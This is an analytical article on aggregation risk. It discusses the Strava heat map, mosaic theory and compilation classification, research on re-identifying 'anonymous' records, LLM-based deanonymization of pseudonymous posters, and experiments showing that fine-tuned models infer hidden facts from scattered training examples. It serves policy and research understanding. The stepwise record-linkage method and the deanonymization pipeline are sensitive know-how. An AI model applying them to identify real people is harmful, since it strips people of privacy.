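# Aggregation risk: how datasets that are harmless item by item can give an AI model dangerous capabilities

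## What aggregation risk means

Aggregation risk is the risk that a collection of data enables a harm that none of its items would enable alone. The concern is older than machine learning. Governments have long used an argument called mosaic theory to justify withholding individually harmless pieces of information that an adversary could combine. The same concern applies to AI models because developers build them from enormous collections of text, images and measurements, and a model may acquire from such a collection a fact or skill that no single item conveys. Officials who protect sensitive information by judging one document at a time could therefore approve every document and still allow a model to gain a dangerous capability.

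The best-known example of harmless records becoming dangerous when combined does not involve AI. In November 2017 Strava, a company whose app records runs and bicycle rides, released a world map showing its users' combined routes as bright lines. According to company figures reported by the cycling site road.cc, the map covered over 1 billion activities by over 10 million athletes, amounting to 3 trillion pairs of coordinates. (Press coverage often gave a figure of 13 trillion GPS points, which matches the image's pixel count as reported in Trend Micro's *Strava Publishes Heatmap, Inadvertently Exposes Military Sites*.) Strava called the map aggregated and anonymised, and had left out activities that users marked as private.

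In late January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a student of international security at the Australian National University, noticed that military bases stood out on Strava's heat map. According to Hsu (2018), in *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets*, Ruser posted images of what seemed to be American forward operating bases in Afghanistan and Turkish patrols in Syria, and other people soon added a French base in Niger and an Italian one in Djibouti. In North America and Europe, so many people record their exercise that the lines blur together. Meyer (2018), in *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets*, pointed out that in a war zone hardly anyone but soldiers and aid workers wears an expensive fitness tracker. A jogging loop in the desert is conspicuous because the area around it is dark, which is visible only when all the users' records are combined on one map.

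The case is a less clear example of aggregation risk than its reputation suggests. Most of the sites were "open secrets" that local reporters had already described, according to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018). The path of a single soldier on patrol could also appear on the map by itself. For some bases, one person's record already held the outline, and the map showed strangers where to look. Hsu found no evidence at the time that anyone had used the map to do harm. The Pentagon was still worried enough to ban its personnel from using geolocation features in operational areas, a policy that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) reported that August.

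### Training, weights and fine-tuning

People read the Strava map by eye. Knowing what training does helps explain how a model could get something comparable from a collection of documents.

A language model is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program takes a passage from the corpus (all the data the developer has gathered), uses the formula to calculate a probability for every word that might come next, and compares the result with the actual next word. It then adjusts each number very slightly to make that word more probable. The program repeats this over the entire corpus. No single passage changes the numbers much, but patterns that recur across many passages repeatedly push them in the same direction.

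Those numbers are the weights, and they store whatever the model has learned. The model still runs if the developer deletes the corpus after training, and anyone who copies the weights file has the model's abilities too. The file has no separate entry for each document that someone could look up or delete. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, makes this point about privacy law, where the rights to correct and delete information depend on someone being able to locate it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) draws a military consequence: American restrictions on bulk personal data do not cover AI models, although models embed representations of their training data.

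Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, or a manufacturer on assembly line records. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, expects demand for such datasets to grow and says that, unlike the public internet data used in initial training, they capture the expertise of skilled professionals. Fine-tuning also complicates any review of data because the model has already been trained on a large amount of other data. Even a reviewer who reads all of the new material together sees only part of the data that shaped the fine-tuned model.

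### Three things that data can yield together

Writers on this subject use "aggregation" for at least three processes, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

Linking records that share a name, a device or an address yields a fact about a person or place. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) describes how an American defence contractor bought openly sold location data in 2016 and used it to follow special forces soldiers from their home bases to a secret staging post in Syria. A phone at an American base is unremarkable and an unidentified phone in northern Syria reveals little, but knowing that they are the same phone exposes the staging post. This takes no AI, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can check the records.

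Inference across many examples yields a latent fact, which the dataset implies as a whole but no single item states. Suppose a thousand delivery receipts each record how long a van took to reach customer 417 from a different town. No receipt gives the customer's address, and two receipts together give only two driving times, but a single place on the map may fit all thousand. A person could find that place with a ruler. A model might infer it during training and later answer questions about customer 417's town with none of the receipts in its prompt. Researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

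Training on a large corpus can also give a model a skill. Ogbogu describes a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a short Reddit post whose writer complained of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and asked where the writer lived. GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where hook turns are a well-known feature of the traffic. Some web page surely links hook turns with Melbourne, so that particular fact need not have come from aggregation. But modern language models have a general ability to guess the home, age or gender of people they have no records on, from small cues in what those people write. This ability can't be written down and handed to someone, as a latent fact can, and it is hard to imagine a single document whose removal would have prevented it.

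### Export control and the argument against reviewing single items

Export control laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information can leave the country or pass to foreigners. The United States has two main sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, meaning civilian products with military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence items. Under both, the exporter checks a particular item, such as a machine tool or a technical drawing, against a list. This item-by-item review works well for machine tools.

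Whether it suits training data is the central question about aggregation risk. The argument that it does not runs as follows:

1. A corpus can give a model a capability that no item in the corpus conveys.
2. Some capabilities of this sort matter for national security.
3. Item-by-item review would clear every item in such a corpus.
4. Therefore item-by-item review is not enough.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that a corpus can teach a model something no single item teaches is about training, so only training experiments can settle it. Researchers have to know what every item contains, which usually means building the dataset themselves. They then train one model with the data and another without it, and test both with no documents in the prompt. The Strava map does not provide this evidence, because no model learned anything from it. The Melbourne answer is impressive,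 but it does not provide this evidence either, because the test did not compare a GPT-4 trained on a given body of text with one that was not.

There is now some evidence that adversaries have used bulk records to harm national security, or have at least made serious attempts to. U.S. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, wrote in an April 2026 letter that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data to target or surveil its personnel. Satter notes that the letter gave no further specifics, and the legislators who published it could not get more information from the Pentagon. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, thinks Iran was probably responsible, but infers this from who was fighting. The Justice Department also warned, in a notice in the Federal Register (2024), that hostile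 governments could use bulk personal data to build profiles of soldiers and officials for blackmail and espionage.

All of this concerns people who hold the records and search them. We can infer much less from it about what a model learns in training. Sherman gives a closer example in MizarVision, a Chinese firm that runs Western and Chinese data through AI to catalogue activity at American bases in the Middle East and to identify particular aircraft and missile defences. But this firm also holds the data and uses AI to sift it. To show that a capability learned in training matters, an evaluator would have to measure what people can do with the model that they could not do without it, in a field where the difference could lead to deaths. Sherman also points out that turning commercial data into intelligence takes money, storage, computing power and analysts, so advanced states can do the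 most damage with it. A model that had already done the analysis would make this easier for everybody else, but would add little for the states that can already do it.

The prediction that reviewers would clear every item could be tested by applying the actual regulations to each item in a real dataset and seeing what gets stopped. Most discussions don't include such a test and rely on the plausible assumption that a reviewer has no ground for stopping a harmless document. American officials have at least acknowledged in writing that harmless data can become risky in combination. In the open-data statute, reproduced by PocketLaw, Congress required agencies deciding what to publish to weigh the risk that a dataset harmless "in isolation" becomes a privacy or confidentiality problem when combined with other information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) extended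 this concern to security and AI by directing agencies to review their data for help it might give to makers of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including through the training of AI systems.

President Trump had revoked that order by late January 2025, according to the text of a later order on CounselStack. The Office of Management and Budget's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memo from the same period, remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*. The memo requires agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before they release anything potentially sensitive. An agency that follows it is no longer reviewing items purely one by one, so the third premise is weaker than it looks for federal data. But the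 exception is narrow, because the memo binds only federal agencies and has them inventory "data assets", which it defines to exclude a simple collection of unrelated data. A broad training corpus looks a good deal like such a collection.

If the three premises hold, it follows without further evidence that reviewing items one by one is not enough. This doesn't settle whether another kind of review would do better, how much it would hamper research and trade, or whether withholding a corpus achieves anything when a rival can gather a similar one from public sources. Anyone proposing a new rule on the basis of this conclusion would need to answer those questions separately.

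The premises also have to be true of the *same* corpus. Laboratory experiments on invented facts could support the first, phone locations in the Gulf the second, and the wording of export regulations the third, but this would not show that all three hold together. A convincing demonstration would take one realistic dataset and show that reviewers pass each item in it and that a model trained on it gains a capability of concern, meaning an ability that could materially help cause severe harm.

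### Two arguments that resemble it

People who want tighter control of data often give other reasons too, including that some documents are dangerous on their own. This is true, and item-by-item review exists to catch them. A separate section of Executive Order 14110 required officials to identify biological sequences that could threaten national security, so that companies making synthetic DNA could screen orders for them. A screener can identify such a sequence without knowing what else is in the customer's files.

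Location data provides examples of both problems, which is one reason people confuse them. Hsu describes how Iraqi insurgents in 2007 used geotagged photographs that soldiers had posted online to locate newly arrived American helicopters, then destroyed four of them with mortars. In March 2026, a French sailor's posted runs revealed the exact position of the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle in mid-voyage. *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) mentions the carrier in its account of a Sky News investigation, which found that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites in Central Command's area. Iran later attacked many of those sites, though the report does not establish that it used Strava to choose them. A security officer who looked at the French sailor's log would have seen the danger at once. The 2017 map is a better example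 of aggregation because many of its routes would have passed such an inspection.

The second argument treats data as an economic asset that a rival should not have. Large, well-prepared datasets are expensive to make and help companies build better products, so a government might want to keep them at home even if no model trained on them could hurt anyone. This argument concerns competitive advantage, whether or not the items are harmless, singly or together. It would justify restricting an excellent archive of insurance claims, but not a set of records that looks worthless and from which a model could learn something lethal. Official documents often mention competitive advantage and dangerous capabilities in the same sentence. The Justice Department's *Data Security* overview describes its restrictions on bulk personal data as "effectively export controls" and lists economic espionage beside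 surveillance and the development of AI and military capabilities. Treating data as an asset can also support releasing it. In its 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget called federal data "a strategic asset" and gave that as a reason to publish more of it.

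## How combined records reveal what none of them states

Linking records about people requires two datasets that cover some of the same people and share some fields. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the classic example. Sweeney bought the voter registration list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (US postcode), birth date and sex. Hospital discharge files, which many states passed to researchers or sold to companies, left out names and addresses but often kept the ZIP code, birth date and sex alongside the diagnosis.

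Suppose a hospital record describes a woman born on 4 March 1951 who lives in ZIP code 02139 and has a heart condition. The linker then proceeds as follows:

1. Search the voter list for women with that birth date and ZIP code.
2. If there is exactly one, take her name.
3. Consider whether an unregistered woman in the same ZIP code might share the birth date, and estimate the risk of a false match.
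4. Write the diagnosis beside the name.

Neither file alone shows that a particular named woman has a heart condition. A reviewer would find no name in the hospital record, and anyone could buy the voter list. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* recounts how Sweeney used these three fields in 1997 to uncover the health information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

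Sweeney calls a set of fields a quasi-identifier if no field in it names anyone but together they pick out one person, or very nearly. It is hard to predict from the individual fields which combinations will do this. Millions of Americans are Black and millions are women, but the 1990 census recorded only two Black women in Hampshire, Illinois, so race, sex and ZIP code almost identify either of them.

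### The arithmetic of singling someone out

Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the number of candidates in half. Halving a population of 330 million Americans 28 times leaves about 1.2 people, so singling out one person takes about 28.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 330 million.

A field with n equally common values supplies log2(n) bits. Sex supplies 1 bit. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used 33,233 ZIP code areas from the 2000 census, which would supply 15.0 bits if they all had the same population. A century of birth dates comes to 36,500 days, or 15.2 bits. Together, the three fields supply about 31 bits, or 2.4 billion possible combinations, roughly seven for each American.

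Thirty-one bits is an upper limit, because people are not spread evenly across the possible values. A value shared by a fraction p of the population supplies log2(1/p) bits, so common values supply fewer. ZIP code 01701 in Massachusetts had 65,001 residents in 1990, so living there supplied about 12 bits rather than 15. The fields also overlap. ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community, so anyone who knew the ZIP code already had a fair idea of a resident's age. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives 29.7 bits for the three fields, but this calculation still treats them as independent.

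That is more than 28.3, but an average doesn't show which places are crowded. Golle found that a 21-year-old man in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, shared his age, sex and ZIP code with 4,099 others, or about eleven men for each birthday.

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that the three fields single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. Golle got 63.3% from the 2000 census and 61% from the 1990 one. He could not explain the gap between his estimate and Sweeney's, but he suspected that it was partly because the 1990 census tables were less detailed at ZIP code level.

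Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the gap between her estimate and Golle's. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into eight age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If the group had no more than 4,380 members, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. But some people share a combination. If 4,380 people were spread at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would have one to themselves. Golle allowed for such coincidences: among n people of the same sex and birth year in a ZIP code, each has a (364/365)^(n−1) chance of sharing a birthday with none of the others. His lower figure is safer to use, and it still implies that most people in the country are unique on these details.

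Putting a name to a unique record requires another list that contains names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) summarises a test of this on Personal Genome Project volunteers, who had put their DNA data online. Of the 1,130 profiles that Sweeney's team examined, about 579 gave a ZIP code, full birth date and sex. The team named 241 of these (42%) using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

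The Future of Privacy Forum called this work important but did not think it discredited de-identification, the practice of stripping names and similar details from data before release. Golle's figures give that view some support. If a publisher gives only the year of birth, the share of Americans whom the three fields single out drops from 63.3% to 0.2%. Leaving out the day and month removes 8.5 bits of identifying information, which may well be enough to protect people in a file with few other details.

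### Film ratings and phone records

A dataset is much harder to repair when each record holds dozens or hundreds of small facts. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It included the dates of the ratings but removed the names, and said that even a subscriber who knew all of his own ratings probably couldn't reliably find his own record.

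*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a program that compares a few of a person's known ratings with every record in the dataset and scores the resemblance. Agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a blockbuster, since fewer subscribers have rated the obscure film. The program declares a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it reports that the person is not in the data.

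To measure how much an attacker would need to know, the two researchers took ratings from the records and added errors to them. Eight ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days, singled out 99% of subscribers. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Singling out one record in this dataset takes about 19 bits of information, and two dated ratings reduced the missing information to around 3 bits. No rating is a quasi-identifier by itself, because hundreds of other subscribers have rated the same film, except for the rarest films.

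Those percentages concern singling out records, and the study named far fewer people than its fame suggests. To find names, Narayanan and Shmatikov turned to the Internet Movie Database, where people post ratings publicly. Its terms of service restricted automated copying, so they tried only a few dozen users and found two matches. Both were very strong, at 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate, but the researchers could not confirm them and called the exercise a proof of concept. They also inferred one man's politics from his opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky. Linking the records recovered his private ratings, but inferring his politics from them was guesswork that depended on an assumption about what people with such ratings believe.

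People's movements are about as distinctive as their taste in films. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people, recorded by the hour and by the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser did little to hide people, because uniqueness fell only as the 1/10 power of the resolution. By that formula, data ten times coarser would still single out about four-fifths as many people.

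Some researchers objected that such results come from small datasets, and that in a larger population more people have records that match someone else's. El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested El Emam's method on real records of a million people. Extrapolating from 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method underestimates because it assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which yields the lowest estimate mathematically possible.

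Farzanehfar and colleagues' own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. This figure is also an extrapolation, and different assumptions about how people move and call lower it. They also proved a minimum of 22%, or some 13 million people, assuming that people's movements are independent of one another. The share also depends on local habits. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, where only 37% of mobile users made frequent calls, and that further points raised this only to about 80%.

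Anyone who knows where a soldier was at four different times could probably find the soldier's phone in a dataset of phone locations, and then see all its other recorded movements. The contractor who followed phones from American bases to Syria did not need their owners' names.

### Linking from ordinary text

All these methods need data in columns, and most of what people write online isn't organized that way. For a long time this protected people who wrote under a pseudonym, because only a patient investigator could collect the scattered clues, and few people were worth the effort.

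In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models remove that protection. They took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names, and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One model summarised each user's posts. A search program converted the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and picked the 100 nearest candidates for each profile. A second model chose the likeliest candidate, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence rating.

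When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix method, which used fields such as employer, city and programming languages, found 0.1%. The search without the reasoning steps found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from those steps, in which models read the candidates and weighed the clues.

In another test, the researchers gave a model web access and profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and asked it to identify the users. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

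These figures probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they used people who had linked their Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn themselves, and such people are presumably less careful than someone with a secret to keep. The right account was also always among the candidates in the 89,000-user test. A smaller trial used people whose identities had actually been withheld, 33 scientists whose names Anthropic had removed from interviews it published. The model proposed identities for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine to be correct but could not fully verify them.

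Lermen and colleagues also tested directly how accumulating remarks makes a person's accounts easier to link. They split the posts of each Reddit user who discussed films into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the two. At 90% precision, the system succeeded for 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common, and for 48.1% of those whose accounts shared ten or more.

Inferring a person's traits is easier than finding their name. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of cooperating language models whose developers reported 85–92% accuracy in extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous posts. A skilled human would recognise the clues used for either task, and the models mainly reduce the effort required.

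The models were given the posts when they answered, so these results are only weak evidence about what a model absorbs in training. The researchers suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit, so memory of the training data may have helped. However, giving the models more time to reason improved the results, which memory alone would not explain.

### Classification by compilation

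Governments have had this problem with their own files for decades, and American secrecy law has a rule for it. Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how officials classify national security information. Under section 1.7(e), they may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that passes two tests:

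1. The association meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

The ordinary standards for classifying information are fairly demanding. The information must belong to the US government, or the government must have produced or controlled it. It must fall into a listed category, such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction. An authorised official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to "identify or describe" the damage.

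A fuel order, a catering contract and a notice cancelling leave might all mention the same airfield in the same week. If together they reveal the date of an operation, an official can name the association and explain the damage that disclosing it would cause. Sweeney's link between a name and a diagnosis would pass the second test but normally fail the first. The classification order could not have applied to Strava's map, because a private company made it from its customers' records.

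Quist, then a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, disputed the idea that harmless items can add up to a secret. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), he argued that a compilation should be unclassified if every item in it is truly unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. He reasoned that each unclassified item does zero damage, so the items together also do zero damage.

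Adding up the harm from each item does not work for linked data, such as the voter list and the hospital file, because the damage comes from the combination. Quist's better argument was that if an adversary can freely obtain all the pieces, classifying the assembled version protects nothing and makes classification look foolish. He concluded that when a compilation does give something away, officials should already have classified one of the pieces.

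This works for the airfield, where withholding the leave notice might be enough, but it is less convincing when the pieces are interchangeable. Quist himself quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin about shipping and production records that each covered a quantity too small to matter but together disclosed significant totals. The bulletin's solution was to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. No record needs secrecy more than the others, so the choice of which to withhold is arbitrary.

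### Mosaic theory and its critics

The compilation rule applies to items an official holds, while mosaic theory also covers pieces an adversary may already have. Government lawyers use the theory to resist lawsuits and requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone ask for federal records.

Two US court decisions did much to establish the principle that harmless records can reveal a secret when combined. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's alleged interception of their messages, which the government refused to confirm or deny. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that even a bare confirmation could help a foreign intelligence service, and compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers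 involved in MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court let the agency withhold even the institutions' names if an observer might use them to identify the researchers.

The reasoning in *Sims* is ordinary linking, with the institution as the shared field. Jaffer (2010) remarks in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument for doing something, which needs more support. According to Just Security, the government has invoked the theory more often against FOIA requests since the September 2001 attacks.

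David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005. Resource Connection's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) reproduces his abstract, in which he calls the theory "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that are "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse and overbreadth. He wanted judges to examine claims based on the theory more closely.

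A mosaic claim is hard to test. The agency says that a record could complete a picture for some adversary, but the judge does not know what other information that adversary has, and often the agency does not know either. If the agency does know, it can hardly explain the picture in open court. If the agency wins, the record stays secret, so nobody finds out whether releasing it would have done harm.

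Almost any fact about a person rules out some candidates. Knowing the person's sex, which is about one bit of information, rules out about half. A standard that covers any record that could contribute to an identification would therefore cover practically every record. The risk from releasing a record depends on how much it narrows the field, given what others can already find, and a mosaic claim need not include any estimate of that.

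The compilation test partly answers Pozen. An official who relies on it must have a specific new association in mind and be able to describe the damage, and the order forbids classification where there is significant doubt. A suspicion that a document might reveal something unspecified when combined with others would not qualify. This matters in court because the FOIA exemption for classified records covers only those that are "in fact properly classified" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*), so a judge can ask what the association is.

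However, an agency can often make a mosaic argument without applying the compilation test. The court in *Halkin* applied the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, and the court in *Sims* applied a statute protecting intelligence sources. The order also states that its instruction about doubtful cases creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Practitioners don't always distinguish the two ideas. Training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2019) put them under a single heading, "Compilation/Mosaic Theory".

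The compilation test requires a definite association, which makes it both useful and limited when applied to AI. Linking records recovers facts that they already imply. The woman in Cambridge, for example, had her heart condition before anyone compared the two files. If training a model on a set of records yields a fact of this kind, an official can at least say what the secret is.

But a skill that a model gains from training is not an association between items. The models that Lermen and colleagues used had learned from a vast amount of other text to judge which casual remarks reveal someone's identity. An official applying section 1.7(e) to that text would have had no association to write down.

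## How a model infers a fact from scattered training examples

Sweeney had to compare the voter list with the hospital file to connect a name with a diagnosis. But a model in training sees only a few passages at a time and never has all the relevant documents together. It might learn only to imitate each kind of document, without picking up a fact that the documents imply only in combination.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that models can infer facts scattered across training examples. They were concerned that if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, a model could still work it out from hints left elsewhere, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Their experiments used harmless facts they devised themselves.

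### The definition and the hidden cities

Their definition of inductive out-of-context reasoning starts from a latent state z, the hidden fact, which is one of a set of possibilities Z. One function, φ_T, generates training documents that depend on z, and another, φ_E, generates test questions that also depend on it. An experiment then has three steps:

1. Draw documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ from φ_T(z) and fine-tune a model on them.
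2. Draw questions from φ_E(z) that differ in form from the documents and that a model can answer well only if it has learned z.
3. Ask the questions with none of the documents in the prompt.

It matters that the questions differ in form from the documents, because a model that has seen thousands of distances and correctly predicts another may have learned only a numerical pattern. If it can name the place the distances were measured from, it has learned something that none of the examples contained.

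In the Locations task, the hidden facts were the identities of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each city a meaningless label, such as City 50337, and wrote 5,045 statements about each, 25,225 in all. About half gave the distance to a known city, and the rest gave a compass direction. For example, one statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that the model could not simply learn the name of a nearby city. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so the model could not match it to a memorised figure.

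Allowing for the error and the rounding, the Santiago statement narrows the location of City 50337 to a ring about 500 kilometres wide, which covers roughly 4% of the Earth's surface. A second distance gives another ring, which usually crosses the first in two places, and a third distance normally shows which place is right. Someone with a globe could therefore find the region from three statements.

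The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, each with different labels and for one pass through the data. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use the inferred city to answer other questions. When asked to pick a common food of the hidden city from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they put 57% probability on the right dish, compared with 20% for random guessing. The training statements never mentioned food, so the models had to combine the inferred location with facts about the country from their earlier training.

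A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous, and the researchers used baselines to rule this out. For open questions, they compared the probability of "Paris" on questions about City 50337 with its average probability on questions about all the hidden cities. These would be equal for a model that always answered "Paris". For multiple-choice questions, they compared the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned models consistently beat these baselines.

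The fine-tuned models were still biased towards famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, they tended to answer Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The researchers therefore used only large, well-known cities, so the 56% comes from favourable cases. A secret installation would usually be less famous than the other candidates, and this evidence suggests that a model would tend to name a better-known place instead.

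### Functions and parities

For the Functions task, the researchers chose 19 simple arithmetic rules, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down, and named each with six random letters. Each training example gave a function's output for one input between −99 and 98. After training, GPT-3.5 could write correct Python code for most of the simple functions and work backwards from an output to an input. It did well even on rules it had probably never seen written down, such as adding 883. But the results were erratic. The model defined "subtract 1" correctly about 65% of the time and showed no sign of having learned "add 5", often writing "add 2" or "add 3" instead. The researchers could not explain the difference.

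All the examples of one function shared its name, which may have helped the model connect them. In Mixture of Functions, the researchers removed the names. Each training example showed three input-output pairs from one of two functions, with no label and no hint that there were two. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five.

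Parity Learning is the purest case of aggregation among the tasks. Each hidden variable is 0 or 1, and each example shows whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. If we know only that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, X2 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we also know that X1 + X3 is even, X2 must be 1. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct values.

### How much one coin flip reveals

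The Coins task allows an exact calculation of how little one example can contribute. The researchers invented four coins, two of them fair, one favouring heads and one favouring tails. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in the training data for half of the models and 80% for the other half. Each training example was a short piece of code that depended on a single flip. The researchers tested whether a model could tell which of the two biases it had been trained on.

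Take the coin that favours heads. A head is slightly more likely if the bias is 0.8, and counts as log₂(0.8/0.7) = 0.193 bits of evidence for 0.8. A tail is more likely if the bias is 0.7, and counts as log₂(0.3/0.2) = 0.585 bits for 0.7. If the true bias is 0.8, the average flip therefore contributes

0.8 × 0.193 − 0.2 × 0.585 ≈ 0.037 bits

towards the right answer. For someone who starts with no preference, being 90% sure means having odds of 9 to 1, or log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. At 0.037 bits per flip, the evidence reaches that level after about 85 flips on average, but some runs of flips are misleading.

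Treutlein and colleagues calculated how many flips it takes to tell whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.7 or 0.8 and be right at least 90% of the time. The best method is to count the heads and choose 0.8 if the count reaches a threshold. With 122 flips, a 0.7 coin gives about 85 heads on average and a 0.8 coin about 98, and choosing 0.8 at 92 or more heads is wrong just under 10% of the time. No method can reach 90% accuracy with fewer flips. Reaching 95% takes 200 flips.

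The models had 1,500 examples for each coin, far more than an ideal statistician would need, but they still did badly when asked directly. Every model preferred the answer 0.8, regardless of the bias it was trained on. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the probabilities assigned to 0.8 to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by training bias. If those probabilities were unrelated to training, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that the four GPT-4 models trained on 0.8 would all rank above the other four.

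The preference for 0.8 may have arisen because the models exaggerated the biases they learned. On the training task, they gave a 0.7 coin about an 82% chance of landing on its favoured side, and a 0.8 coin about a 97% chance. To test whether the answers reflected what the models had learned, the researchers rescored them against these exaggerated values, but the results were inconclusive.

Information from at least a hundred or so examples had evidently reached the weights. Asking just one of these models for the exact bias would have revealed nothing, because they all gave the same answer. The difference showed only when the models were compared. GPT-4 did much better on practical questions, such as whether a coin was fair or how much to bet on heads, and a person trying to exploit a biased coin would need little more than those answers.

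### The same examples in a prompt

The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the training examples and reasoned from them only when questioned. They put up to 200 relevant examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any working. It did no better than the baselines on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On the two function tasks, it beat the baselines but did worse than the fine-tuned models. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference.

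If GPT-3.5 cannot find the city when given 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling distances from memory without writing them out. The researchers therefore concluded that the models probably learned the hidden values during fine-tuning. The comparison does not show that training is generally a better way to draw such inferences, because the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate learning from training and did not try to improve the prompts. They also found that GPT-4o, a later model, did better on Locations from a prompt, though still worse than fine-tuned models. The ban on written working was also a severe handicap for a task that a person would solve by drawing circles on a map.

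"Connecting the Dots" (2024) describes models of that time as unlikely to infer safety-relevant facts from scattered training examples, because this would require much more complex reasoning than its tasks did. Performance on those tasks also varied a great deal between runs and with the wording of the questions. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

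### What changes inside the model

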